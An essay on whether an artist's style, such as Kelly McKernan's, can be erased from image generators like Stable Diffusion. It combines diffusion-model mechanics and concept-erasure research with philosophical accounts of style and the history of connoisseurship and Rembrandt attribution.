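# Can an artistic style be removed from a generative model?

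## What would it take for a style to be a removable part of a model?

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney produce pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. A user who adds an artist's name to the prompt often gets a new picture in that artist's style, and many artists object. Since 2023 researchers have been working on ways to change a trained model so that it stops imitating a chosen artist. Whether they can succeed depends partly on engineering and partly on what an artistic style is.

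Kelly McKernan, a painter in Nashville, appears in both the lawsuits and the research. McKernan works in watercolour and acrylic, often painting female figures in bright greens, blues, pinks and purples. In 2022 they began to find pictures online that resembled their work but that they had not made. People were typing McKernan's name into image generators, and TIME reported evidence of more than 11,000 such images on Midjourney's chat server alone. Noveck and O'Brien (2023) report in *‘I had rent due yesterday, and I’m $200 short’* that McKernan asked some of the companies not to use the artist's work this way and got no answer. In January 2023 McKernan and two other artists sued Midjourney, the online gallery DeviantArt, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

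Suppose a developer now agrees to a stronger request and promises a model that cannot paint like McKernan. This promise could mean three things, and a developer can deliver one without the others. Typing McKernan's name might have no effect, or no prompt might produce a picture in their style. The
third possibility, which is closer to what McKernan asked for, is that McKernan's paintings had no influence on the model.

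The complaint is mostly about imitated style rather than copied pictures. McKernan told TIME that the images felt like "unfinished sketches in my head that I hadn't even put onto paper yet". Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used McKernan as one of five test cases in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They did not see Stable Diffusion reproduce any particular artwork, but they considered it undeniable that the model had captured the artists' styles. Models also memorise some training images almost exactly, and that problem is easier to state because anyone can compare the copy with the original. An imitation of a style has no single original, and a list of the pictures it must not resemble would have to include paintings that McKernan has not made yet.

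Sometimes one picture involves both copying and imitating a style. *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) describes ChatGPT putting the signatures of real cartoonists, including Brendan Loper, on newly generated cartoons in the style of the *New Yorker*. Copyright law also treats copying a picture differently from imitating a style.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

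Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes noise step by step until a picture remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design. Training needs a very large number of images with captions, 2.3 billion of them for Stable Diffusion according to Willison (2022). At each training step the program takes an image, mixes in some random noise, and has the network predict what noise it added. The quantity that training tries to make small is

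$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\,\big\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program really added, $z_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, $c$ is the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. (To save computing, $z_t$ is a compressed version of the image. A separate network does the compressing, and turns the result back into pixels at the end.)

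Generation reverses the process. The program starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats this for perhaps 50 steps.

This procedure slightly adjusts the same weights for each of McKernan's paintings as for every other image, and no step stores the paintings under McKernan's name. McKernan told KCRW, a California radio station, that the data included more than 50 of their artworks. If 50 of these were among the 2.3 billion images, they made up about one in every 46 million.

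The prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that turns words into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, arranged so that similar items lie close together. The image network then consults these embeddings through layers that use cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each region of the unfinished image supplies a query, a row of $Q$, and each word of the prompt supplies a key in $K$ and a value in $V$. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for how relevant each word is to each region. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns each region's scores into proportions that add up to one, and the region receives the words' values mixed in those proportions. A name in the prompt can affect the picture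 only through this calculation, and Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention weights a "gateway to the prompt". Other layers operate whatever the prompt contains and, in the same paper's example, contribute to the look of a car even when the word "car" is absent.

One more step makes the prompt count for more. In Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the training program discards some captions at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the program makes both predictions and combines them:

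$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

Ho and Salimans write this with a weight $w$, where $\alpha=1+w$. With $\alpha=1$, the result is the prediction with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. If the network predicts 0.2 at some point without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then $\alpha=7.5$, a typical setting, gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Raising $\alpha$ makes the pictures sharper, closer to the prompt and less varied.

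The bracket in this formula is the model's estimate of what the prompt adds. When the prompt is "Kelly McKernan", the bracket is the closest thing in the system to McKernan's style on its own, and the first erasure method trains the model to move in the opposite direction. The bracket may also contain things other than the style.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. In the usual design, the prompt and the answer form one continuous sequence, so there is no separate text encoder between a novelist's name and the prose that follows it. Some image generators now work this way too. OpenAI (2025) describes the one it built into ChatGPT as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before, whereas the company's earlier DALL·E used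 diffusion. Erasure research has been slow to adopt these newer models. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022.

### Deleting from a database and deleting from a model

A company can delete a customer from a database by removing one row, without changing the others. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can do this with a model. The weights contain no separate entry for a training image, and the weights that help to draw McKernan's figures also help to draw other people's figures.

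There is also no exact key to look up. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embedding of the prompt "a photo of church". At a moderate noise level, an image classifier still had "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures, and the churches disappeared only under heavy noise. Many nearby embeddings therefore produce churches, and an edit aimed at one of them may leave the others unchanged. A church is an object, though, and the embeddings that produce a style could be more or less spread out.

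Bogen and colleagues separate two aims that people often conflate as "unlearning". Removal means ensuring that chosen training data had no influence on the model. In the strict case, the developer retrains the model from scratch without that data. Suppression means making a kind of output less likely, regardless of what the model still encodes.

Removing images from the training data takes a lot of computation and does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar ones. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to exclude explicit images, and Gandikota and colleagues put the training at 150,000 hours of processor time. On a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, they counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Some of the 417 may be due to explicit images that the filter missed. But models also generalise, and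 a model that had never seen a picture by McKernan could still combine flowing outlines, watercolour and bright greens that it had learned from other people's pictures.

A style can be suppressed without changing the model's weights. In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, while still permitting, according to Fortune (2025), "broader studio styles". For a later model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes filters that check both the request before it reaches the image model and the picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports the same basic approach for the successor. Such measures suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out.

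A name can also lose its effect more or less by accident. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out in November 2022, users found that "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular prompt phrase naming a game illustrator, no longer worked. Some assumed that Stability AI had taken artists' pictures out of the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this. According to The Decoder, he said that switching to a different text encoder had changed the results. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, still thought it reasonable to suspect that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. The model would have passed a removal test that used only the name, even though, on Mostaque's account, nobody had removed the paintings from the training data.

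Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a named concept, here an artist's style, but keeps its other abilities. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, erasure is a form of suppression, despite its name, because it edits the weights after the training data has already influenced the model.

### Three conditions

Erasing McKernan's style from a model is equivalent to deleting a record from a database only if a developer can identify the style, separate it from the rest of the model and keep it out permanently.

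Identification means being able to tell which outputs are in the style. Without it, a developer cannot say what to erase or check afterwards that it has gone. Identification would fail if there were no clear boundary between McKernan's work and that of similar painters, and there is some evidence of this problem. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by one artist and a further image, then asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made the further image. Genuine works scored 3.85 on average, works by a similar artist (Kirbi Fagan, in McKernan's case) scored 3.16, and Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21. With scores this close, a rule strict enough to catch the imitations would also catch the similar artist's work. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the panel was small and an average over five cases could hide one artist whom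 everybody recognises.

Separation means that a style can be removed with little else. It would fail if the style consisted of things that other artists also use. McKernan described their style to KCRW as electric art nouveau, and to Noveck and O'Brien as "surreal, ethereal". Under the instructions that Willison (2023) quotes for ChatGPT's use of DALL·E 3, an earlier image generator, ChatGPT was to replace a recent artist's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. McKernan's description supplies most of these details, and none of them is unique to McKernan. Erasing them all would damage the model's ability to produce a great deal of other art. Erasing only the combination would work if the model represents it as something distinct from its parts, but nobody can assume that in advance.

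When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by editing the layers outside cross-attention, parts of his manner also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. Editing only cross-attention left those other styles almost unchanged, but it erased Van Gogh's style only for prompts that mentioned him by name.

Removal is permanent if the style can't easily be brought back. Gandikota and colleagues call their edit permanent in that it changes the model's weights and leaves no filter for a user to switch off. That is an advantage over a filter, but it doesn't guarantee that the style is gone for good. Xiang and colleagues argue that many methods redirect the prompt to something else and leave the underlying visual ability intact, so a user might still be able to access it another way.

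A user might also teach the model the style again with an adapter, a small set of added weights trained on a few examples. The common kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin tables of numbers, whose product is added to a large table of the original weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 4 trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. McKernan's paintings are still on the web, so anyone with an open model could try this with a few dozen of the paintings.

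No edit can completely prevent a style from being retrained into a model, since even a model never trained on McKernan's work could learn the style from the same few dozen pictures. A fair test of permanence is therefore whether restoring the style takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. If it takes much less, the edited model still contained the style in some form.

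## What do philosophers mean by an artist's style?

Philosophers of art distinguish general style from individual style. Many artists share a general style, such as Impressionism or Cubism, while an individual style belongs to one artist. Hopkins and Riggle (2021) say in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* that a work only needs the right collection of features to be in a general style. A picture painted today by someone who has never heard of Monet could therefore be Impressionist. They say individual style is a feature of the artist that shows in the work. Philosophers disagree about which feature that is, and some deny that individual style is a feature of the artist at all.

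Richard Wollheim, a British philosopher who wrote mainly about painting, distinguished most sharply between general and individual style. He thought that historians had invented general styles to sort pictures and could redraw them whenever their interests changed. Bradley (2015), in *Pictorial Representation and the Significance of Style*, sides with Jason Gaiger, who objects that historians try to correct and improve their use of terms for general styles, and that these terms help people understand the pictures. But she keeps Wollheim's basic contrast. Riggle (2015), in *Personal Style and Artistic Style*, draws it by saying that a general style is just a set of features, whereas an individual style explains why an artist's works have some of their features.

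OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists, with its exception for studio styles, roughly follows this distinction. Removing Impressionism from a model would mean stopping the model from producing a set of features. The requirements for removing an individual style depend on what an individual style is.

El Greco, who worked in Toledo around 1600, painted the clouds in *View of Toledo* and *The Vision of Saint John* with the same peculiar colours and stretched shapes as his human figures. Suppose a developer erases El Greco's style from a model, and the model then generates a picture with clouds exactly like these. Philosophers would disagree about whether the picture is in El Greco's style, and so about whether the erasure has failed.

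### Style as features of the work

An artist's style can include the choice of subject as well as how it is presented. Bradley repeats Nelson Goodman's example of two historians who write about the same period, one in terms of battles and the other in terms of social changes. Their styles differ partly in what they write about. Goodman, a Harvard philosopher, called the common formula that subject is what an artist says and style is how the artist says it "full of faults". The formula fails for buildings, abstract paintings and most music, which have a style but no subject. Goodman also denied that style depends on an artist's conscious choice among alternatives.

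Goodman, as quoted by Bradley, defines style as the features of a work's "symbolic functioning" that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school. Symbolic functioning covers what a work says, exemplifies or expresses. El Greco's signature and the chemistry of his paint may help show that a canvas is his, but they are not part of its style because they contribute nothing to what the picture symbolises.

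The main attraction of this definition is that it leaves out the artist's mind. Someone can look for the features without knowing what El Greco was like. Hopkins and Riggle reject accounts of this kind but admit that they have some support, since a computer could perhaps produce work in a distinctive style, and some artists feel that their work comes from somewhere beyond themselves.

The machine-learning paper *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) similarly defines an artist's style as a set of elements, or signature, that recurs across many works.

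The philosopher Jenefer Robinson objected to Goodman's account by imagining two canvases, each a field of red crossed vertically by three thin bands. One is by the American abstract painter Barnett Newman. The other is Robinson's unfinished plan for her living room, where the bands mark the places for a screen, a sofa and a set of shelves. Nobody could tell the two apart by looking, but only one of them is in Newman's style. Goodman could answer that bands standing for furniture do not symbolise what Newman's bands symbolise, but then nobody could identify the style from the visible surface alone. Bradley adds that the account is circular, because one must already know something about the style to know which features of a picture are stylistic.

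In *Artistic style*, her entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robinson (1998) also objects that a list of recurrent features leaves out a style's unified "physiognomy", its expressive character as a whole.

This is still the most convenient account for a developer. If a style is a set of characteristic features, a model can produce El Greco's style in the full sense, and the developer has a definite target. But Goodman's definition treats authors, periods and schools alike, so an individual style differs from a general style only in having one well-known practitioner. The definition doesn't guarantee that a given set of features belongs to only one artist. Italian Mannerists such as Parmigianino, for example, also painted elongated figures.

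### Style as something in the artist

Wollheim held that an individual style has "psychological reality", meaning that it is part of how the artist's mind and trained hand work. According to Riggle, Wollheim thought this involved concepts for artistic resources such as outline and shading, rules for using those resources, and a disposition to act on the rules. Riggle gives an example, which he admits is fanciful, in which the Italian still-life painter Giorgio Morandi might have followed rules to avoid outlines, keep the lighting uniform and use earth colours, all under a higher rule that the canvas should be simple and clean. Rules like these explain why the features of a style belong together, which a list of the features cannot do.

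Riggle objects that Wollheim said very little about the disposition. Riggle imagines a man who learns at art school to paint anything in a thousand different ways, none of which appeals to him as *his* way. This man has all the concepts and rules but no style, so whatever he lacks must be the important part. Like him, Stable Diffusion can produce images in a great many manners, none of which is its own.

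Robinson proposed that the missing part is personality. On her account, style is a way of doing things that expresses the artist's character, attitudes and qualities of mind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this would explain why some recurring features, such as a signature, are not stylistic, since they express nothing about the artist's character. It would also explain why the same feature can be stylistic in one artist's work and not in another's, and why a style is unified, since a personality is unified.

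Robinson herself supplied the standard counterexample to the view that style expresses the author's personality. Tolstoy was arguably quarrelsome and intolerant, but the personality that comes across in *Anna Karenina* is compassionate. On that view, the novel's compassion could not be part of Tolstoy's style. She responded that style expresses the personality of the "implied author", the person who seems from the book to have written it, rather than that of the real author. Riggle thinks this gives up too much, because the aim was to find something real in the artist's psychology, and a merely implied personality isn't in anybody's psychology.

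Arthur Danto, an American philosopher and art critic, also tied style to the person, but to how the person sees the world. He borrowed the Comte de Buffon's saying that style is "the man himself". He thought an artist's way of seeing comes out spontaneously in the work, so the artist does not pick a style from a range of options. He contrasted style with manner, a routine method of production, so on his view a forgery can look exactly like the original and still have no style.

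Artists may not choose their styles. Bradley recounts how Matisse watched a slow-motion film of himself drawing and saw his hand make "a strange journey of its own" before the pencil touched the paper, which he had not known it did. But Riggle objects that style cannot be only "the man himself", since everyone is a particular person but not everyone has a style. We criticise young artists for not having developed one yet, which suggests that a style is an achievement.

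If style is a fact about the artist's mind, El Greco's style was never in the model. Training on his pictures may teach a model to stretch figures and give the clouds matching shapes, but it does not give the model his temperament, his habits of hand or his way of seeing. On this view, a developer could truthfully promise, without changing the model, that it could not paint in El Greco's style.

### Style as how the work seems to have been made

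Robinson's move to the implied author means that a model can produce the style after all, because a generated picture can suggest a personality just as a painted one can. Kendall Walton, another American philosopher, had already made a similar move with what he called the apparent artist. As Bradley explains, Walton observed that we call poems witty and paintings morbid, but that it is hard to imagine a witty tulip or a morbid mountain. He concluded that such words have to do with human action, and that a work's style depends on how someone appears to have made it. A painting in a flamboyant style looks as if the painter made it flamboyantly, whatever the painter really did.

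Walton's account fits image generators surprisingly well, because it only requires that a work appear to have been made in a certain way. Stable Diffusion applies no paint, but its pictures can look as though someone painted them in a hurry.

Bradley's main objection is that nearly all the actions Walton has in mind are ways of handling materials, such as dropping paint instead of brushing it. That leaves out the choice of subject, although Goodman had shown that it is sometimes part of style.

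Walton accepted that how a picture appears also depends on what the viewer knows. In another of his examples, a society has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs that share the design of Picasso's *Guernica* but stick out from the wall to varying degrees. To people there, Picasso's flat version would seem cold and lifeless instead of violent. Similarly, a viewer who thinks El Greco painted the stormy clouds may see a feverish hand at work, while a viewer who knows they came from a generator may not. Editing the model's weights can change the clouds but not what viewers know about them.

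### Style as the expression of ideals

In his own proposal, developed with Robert Hopkins, Riggle keeps Wollheim's idea that style is psychologically real but replaces personality with ideals. An artist may want her work to be bold, calming or clean, and may discover exactly what she wants only while making it. In their final definition, a work is in an artist's individual style if it exhibits a Gestalt (an overall organisation that people experience as a whole) that expresses the artist's ideals for her work.

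This view accommodates Tolstoy, who could have valued compassion in his novels without being a compassionate man. It also gives a reason why styles tend to be unified. An ideal such as economy is abstract, so it affects line, colour, composition and choice of detail all at once. Each of those features also has to serve the artist's other ideals, which is possible only if the ideals fit together reasonably well. Hopkins and Riggle call unity a tendency and accept that a disunified body of work might still have a style.

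Hopkins and Riggle illustrate their account with clouds. They think El Greco sought exaggeration and "febrile excess". He could have pursued that without painting any clouds, so painting clouds is arguably not part of his style. But the way he painted them is, because any clouds he included had to have the same energy as his figures. The nineteenth-century landscape painter Jean-Baptiste-Camille Corot is the reverse case. He seems to have wanted to capture the quiet beauty of ordinary days, so his choice to paint partly cloudy skies expresses his ideals. His clouds look more or less like real clouds, and Hopkins and Riggle ask the reader to imagine that he did not much mind how he painted them.

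They then imagine a student who learned to paint clouds from El Greco and paints them his way purely out of habit. The clouds look exactly like El Greco's, but they are not part of the student's style because they express none of the student's ideals. A search for recurring features would still count them as part of that style.

Hopkins and Riggle admit that readers may disagree about such cases. Another worry is practical: their description of El Greco's ideals rests on his pictures, since they cite nothing he said about his aims. If critics have to infer the ideals from the features, they start with the features, as Goodman does, and then use the ideals to explain and sort them.

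### Can a model work in somebody else's style?

Hopkins and Riggle divide the question of when a work is in an artist's style into two. The first, which they call Belonging, is what makes a work belong to a certain individual style. The second, Ownership, is what makes that style a particular artist's. They think Ownership probably depends on history, so that a style is El Greco's because he created or developed it. Belonging depends largely on the character of the work, but also on its history, because a work can express only what helped to shape it.

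If we keep the questions separate, we can say that one person works in another's style. Hopkins and Riggle give the examples of forgers and workshop assistants, though Danto would have disagreed about the forgers.

Thomson-Jones (2026) argues in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules of generative AI imitate some functions of agency but cannot produce agency. If she is right, a model would have no ideals of its own to express, and a generated El Greco would have only the look of his style. Telling an artist that the model never had their style would still be a poor answer to their complaint. McKernan, for one, objects to the look, so a developer would have to remove the look.

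A generated picture might, however, express El Greco's ideals in the least demanding sense of "express" that Hopkins and Riggle consider. In that sense, a work expresses an ideal if the ideal helped to cause the work to be as it is and someone could discover this by examining the work. El Greco's ideals shaped his paintings, the paintings helped to shape the model's weights, and the weights shape the generated picture. The example of the student with the borrowed clouds doesn't settle the matter, because Hopkins and Riggle say only that the clouds are not in the *student's* style and don't say whether they are in El Greco's.

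Whether retraining can remove a style depends on what a style is. Suppose a developer retrains a model without McKernan's paintings, or any pictures derived from them, and it still produces the look. On a features account, the developer has failed. If a work in McKernan's style must owe something to McKernan's ideals, the developer has succeeded, even if the new pictures are indistinguishable from the old model's. An artist may reasonably want both removal, which suits a historical idea of style, and suppression, which suits one based on features.

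### Style as something audiences construct

The French philosopher Michel Foucault doubted that either the artist or the work contained anything for these theories to describe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises his view of style as a social construction, in which readers and institutions treat certain texts as the work of an "author" and use the idea of a unified style as one of the principles for grouping those texts together.

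People's judgements of style depend on who they are, which gives Foucault's view some support. Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2024), in *Copying style, Extracting value*, trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 30 images by each of four professional illustrators in New York, then interviewed the illustrators about the results. The illustrators tended to rate the copies of one another's work as more successful than the copies of their own. If this holds more widely, an artist and a client could disagree about whether an imitation has the artist's style.

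The result comes from only four people, so it is suggestive at best. A simpler explanation than Foucault's is that illustrators know their own work better and notice more of what is missing. And if readers and viewers created all of a style, it would be hard to say what El Greco's student had learned from him.

On Foucault's view, the developer would have removed El Greco's style once the relevant public stopped grouping the model's pictures with his. This is awkward because a big exhibition or a new book about El Greco could change how people group the pictures, even if nobody had touched the model. The developer would also have to decide whose judgement counts.

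### Can style come apart from subject matter?

A developer who erases a style usually wants the model to keep drawing the same subjects in other ways. Porquet and colleagues trace this separation of style from subject to Heinrich Wölfflin, an art historian born in 1864, who analysed the form of artworks and ignored their subjects. The examples of Goodman's historians and Corot's clouds are both reasons to doubt that the two can be completely separated. If Corot's choice of plain fields on partly cloudy days belongs to his style, removing the whole style would also remove some of his subject matter.

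The critic A. C. Bradley made a more radical objection in a lecture on poetry. He distinguished a poem's subject, which other poems can share, from its substance, which is the subject as this particular poem presents it. Many poems have the fall of man as their subject, but nobody can reword the substance of one without changing it, so substance and form are inseparable. Helen Bradley extends the argument to pictures. Two paintings of the same landscape differ in what they emphasise and leave out, and these differences are not purely formal.

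Peter Lamarque, a philosopher of literature, takes the milder view that whether two works have the same content depends on what one is interested in. Someone who wants to know only whether a picture contains a saint and some clouds can find the same content in many styles. Image generators mostly deal with content in this thin sense, and a developer can hope to keep it while changing the rest.

Corot is still a problem because even the thin subject is part of his style. A developer could stop the word "Corot" from producing cloudy fields but still let the model paint them on request. That would be a sensible compromise, but a user who described such a scene in detail would still get part of Corot's style. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove a subject that every landscape painter needs. So if subject matter is part of the style, completely separating the style from the subject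 is impossible in principle, and the practical question is how much of the style a developer can leave in the model.

Artists' reactions to imitations suggest that current models reproduce some parts of a style much better than others. The four illustrators found that the adapters reproduced colours, shading and textures, but that the results were never more than a combination of these elements. They said they conveyed style through what they depicted as well as how it looked.

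*The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reactions from a larger group. Twelve artists each supplied three works, and ChatGPT made two new pictures from each work. The artists rated how far they recognised their own artistic language in the results, giving an average of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 10. When the researchers compared the images by computer, colour and texture matched far better than composition.

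I would not put much weight on the mismatch in composition, since the researchers asked ChatGPT for a "different composition and concept". ChatGPT also worked from one picture at a time, which is not much to learn a style from. The artists' low ratings are more informative, and they suggest that a model can capture the surface of a style and miss what the artist cares about. An imitation like that may still be good enough for a client who would otherwise have hired the artist.

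### Artists who change, and works nobody has made

Artists also change their styles. The philosopher Judith Genova argued from this against theories that locate style in the person, because an artist can adopt a new style without a severe change of personality. Bradley replies that Picasso's Blue Period and Rose Period were both deeply personal ways of working, so both can be his. Hopkins and Riggle can say that he owned more than one style, since Belonging and Ownership are separate questions. Either way, a request to erase "Picasso's style" covers several different kinds of picture, and an edit based on one period may miss the others.

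A style also extends to works the artist never made. On Hopkins and Riggle's account, this is possible because new features can express the same ideal. If El Greco had painted a bowl of fruit, the picture could have been in his style without any clouds or elongated saints, so a list of features from his surviving works would be a poor guide to how it would look. For a dead artist, this mostly affects borderline cases. A living artist such as McKernan can start painting differently next year, but a developer who erased the style from a model today would have only the existing paintings to work from.

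## How do experts decide who painted a picture?

Many old paintings have no signature, or a misleading one, so museums and auction houses need someone to decide who made them. Art historians call this attribution, and a connoisseur is someone who does it mainly by looking. Burke (2025) follows connoisseurship from the start of the seventeenth century and describes a long debate about whether connoisseurs' judgments are reliable.

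Experts' record in attributing paintings is useful evidence about whether a style can be identified, which is the first of the three conditions for removing it. If experts can tell Rembrandt's paintings from his pupils', something in the paintings must mark them as his. A developer might then be able to look for the same thing in a model's output.

### Ears, hands and clouds

Giovanni Morelli, an Italian senator with a medical degree, published the best-known method of attribution in the 1870s, under the name of an invented Russian scholar. Ginzburg (1980), in *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes*, explains that Morelli looked at ear lobes, fingernails and the shapes of fingers and toes, which he thought painters repeated "by force of habit, almost unconsciously". He thought other connoisseurs were wrong to concentrate on a painter's most obvious traits, such as the smiles of Leonardo's women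 or the way Perugino's central figures raise their eyes to heaven, because a copyist could imitate those most easily.

To use the method, a connoisseur first studies as many works known to be by the artist as possible and notes how the artist draws some minor detail. The connoisseur then checks that this way of drawing it isn't just typical of the artist's school, and finally looks for it in the doubtful picture. In *Italian Masters in German Galleries*, Morelli also recommended studying drawings, because restorers had repainted so many old pictures that the artist's hand was often invisible. He wanted reasons that rested on "tangible facts perceptible to every observing eye", but warned that learning to see them took very long practice.

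One of Morelli's examples is a portrait in the Uffizi in Florence that bears the signature of the Venetian painter Giovanni Bellini. Morelli thought the clouds in it looked like cotton. He considered such clouds peculiar to Niccolò Rondinello, a pupil of Bellini who often signed his own pictures with Bellini's name, so he attributed the portrait to Rondinello despite the signature.

History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli* credits Morelli with 46 new attributions in one Dresden gallery. The most sensational was a reclining Venus that he recognised as a Giorgione. The gallery had thought it was Sassoferrato's copy of a lost Titian.

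Some of Morelli's critics found it odd to look for an artist's personality where the artist made the least effort. Theories of style also differ on whether such details belong to an artist's style. If Botticelli painted ears purely out of habit, Hopkins and Riggle would have to exclude them from his individual style, like the borrowed clouds of El Greco's student. The ears would still help identify him, as a signature does. Wollheim, who counted the trained hand as part of style, could include them.

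Bernard Berenson, an American connoisseur, adopted Morelli's method and became the most famous attributor of Italian paintings in the twentieth century. An 1894 article, *New Publications*, described connoisseurship as a "new science still begging for admission among recognised sciences". The article defined the connoisseur's work as finding resemblances so close that they indicate the same author.

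In 1907, Berenson published his case for attributing a *Virgin and Child* to Masaccio. According to *A Free Art History Course*, he compared the painting with Masaccio's frescoes in the Brancacci Chapel in Florence. The seated Virgin has almost the same shape as a seated Saint Peter there, the hands are similar, and an angel's ears sit very low on the head, as they do in the frescoes. Nobody has contested the attribution. However, he was comparing a panel with frescoes. Filippino Lippi had also finished part of the chapel, so a connoisseur who mistook Lippi's work there for Masaccio's would learn the wrong painter's traits.

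### How often are connoisseurs right?

Most of these pictures have no document showing who painted them, so critics usually judge a connoisseur by how far later experts agree with the attributions. Schwartz (2016), in *The transparent connoisseur 4*, did this for the early Italian paintings in Berenson's own collection. Berenson had published attributions for 87 of them. A new catalogue of the collection agrees with 45, counting four near misses, and rejects the other 42.

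That is about half, but by Schwartz's count, someone else had already named the artist in 38 of the 45 successes. Berenson proposed new artists for 23 paintings, and only three of these attributions still stand outright. Schwartz credits him with one of the three, because Berenson had first published the other two as the work of other artists.

Nearly all of Berenson's errors attributed the painting to a better artist whose work was more valuable. In 1916 he bought a *Lamentation* as a work of Bellini's school, then repeatedly published it as a Bellini. The new catalogue attributes it to Michele da Verona.

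The score may slightly understate Berenson's skill. For 17 of the 38 paintings that supposedly came with the right name, Schwartz had no record of the name at purchase and inferred it from the first insurance list or the owners' notes. Fred Kline, another art historian, replied that dealers went to Berenson to find out what they had, so some of those names could have come from Berenson himself. The paintings that arrived with no name may also have been unusually hard to attribute.

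Forgeries are a stricter test of experts' judgment because the truth sometimes comes out. In 1928 the Berlin dealer Otto Wacker exhibited a group of unknown paintings as Van Goghs, saying they belonged to a Russian aristocrat fleeing the Bolsheviks. Frank and Frank (2020) recount in *Analysis of Dutch Master Paintings with Convolutional Neural Networks* that the fakes deceived Baart de la Faille, who had compiled the first full catalogue of Van Gogh's works. Other people doubted them as soon as the exhibition opened. Wacker went to prison for 19 months.

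Van Gogh is a good target for forgers because he gave paintings away, left some unsigned, and described others in letters that a forger can use as instructions. Artists with a small body of work are forged too. Only 36 authentic Vermeers are known, yet Han van Meegeren famously forged Vermeer during the Nazi era. Having so few genuine pictures to compare may even make it easier to pass off an unusual forgery as an unknown side of the artist.

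### How many Rembrandts are there?

The best-documented dispute concerns Rembrandt, who had around a hundred students. The National Gallery of Art's *Issues of Attribution in the Rembrandt Workshop* describes how each generation of scholars has had its own idea of his genius, and so its own list of his paintings. CODART's *A Corpus of Rembrandt Paintings Volume VI* gives the number of paintings on two of the later lists.

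| Date | Who was counting | Paintings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1836 | John Smith, a dealer | 614 |
| Early 1900s | Wilhelm von Bode and his circle | more than 700 |
| 1969 | Horst Gerson | 435 |
| 1986 | Christian Tümpel | 280 |
| 1989 | Rembrandt Research Project, on course for | about 260 |
| 2014 | Ernst van de Wetering, for the same project | 340 |

The 60 paintings that separate van de Wetering's total from Tümpel's were not new discoveries. Scholars already knew them and had rejected them.

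The Rembrandt Research Project began with the doubts of Bob Haak, a young assistant at the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. While arranging a Rembrandt exhibition in 1956, he could not believe that one artist had painted everything in it. In *On Rembrandtness*, Schwartz (2016) describes how, from 1968, a team of Dutch art historians travelled in changing pairs to examine every Rembrandt they could. They put accepted paintings in group A, rejected ones in group C, and only about 5 per cent in group B, for undecided cases. They used laboratory tests and detailed descriptions but gave little weight to subject matter, archives or provenance (the record of a painting's past owners). They assumed that authorship was a property of the painted object that they could find by observing and comparing.

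In the first three volumes of results, published from 1982 to 1989, the team rejected many famous pictures attributed to Rembrandt. In December 1989 alone, it announced that 39 were not genuine. Van de Wetering, one of its members, came to think that his colleagues were rejecting anything that differed too much from their idea of how Rembrandt painted. He took over the project in 1993 and began to accept some of the rejected paintings as Rembrandts again.

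A self-portrait dated 1635, now at Buckland Abbey in Devon, was rejected as a Rembrandt and later accepted again. In 1989 the project put it in group C, citing clumsy arms, a "weak and insensitive" area around the eyes and an X-ray untypical of Rembrandt. When the owner died in 2008, Sotheby's estimated that it would fetch about £20,000. The National Trust had it examined in a laboratory and cleaned. Van de Wetering said he was satisfied that it was by Rembrandt, and in 2014 it went on display with an estimated value of £30 million. Schwartz complains that van de Wetering never explained why the faults he and his colleagues had listed no longer counted.

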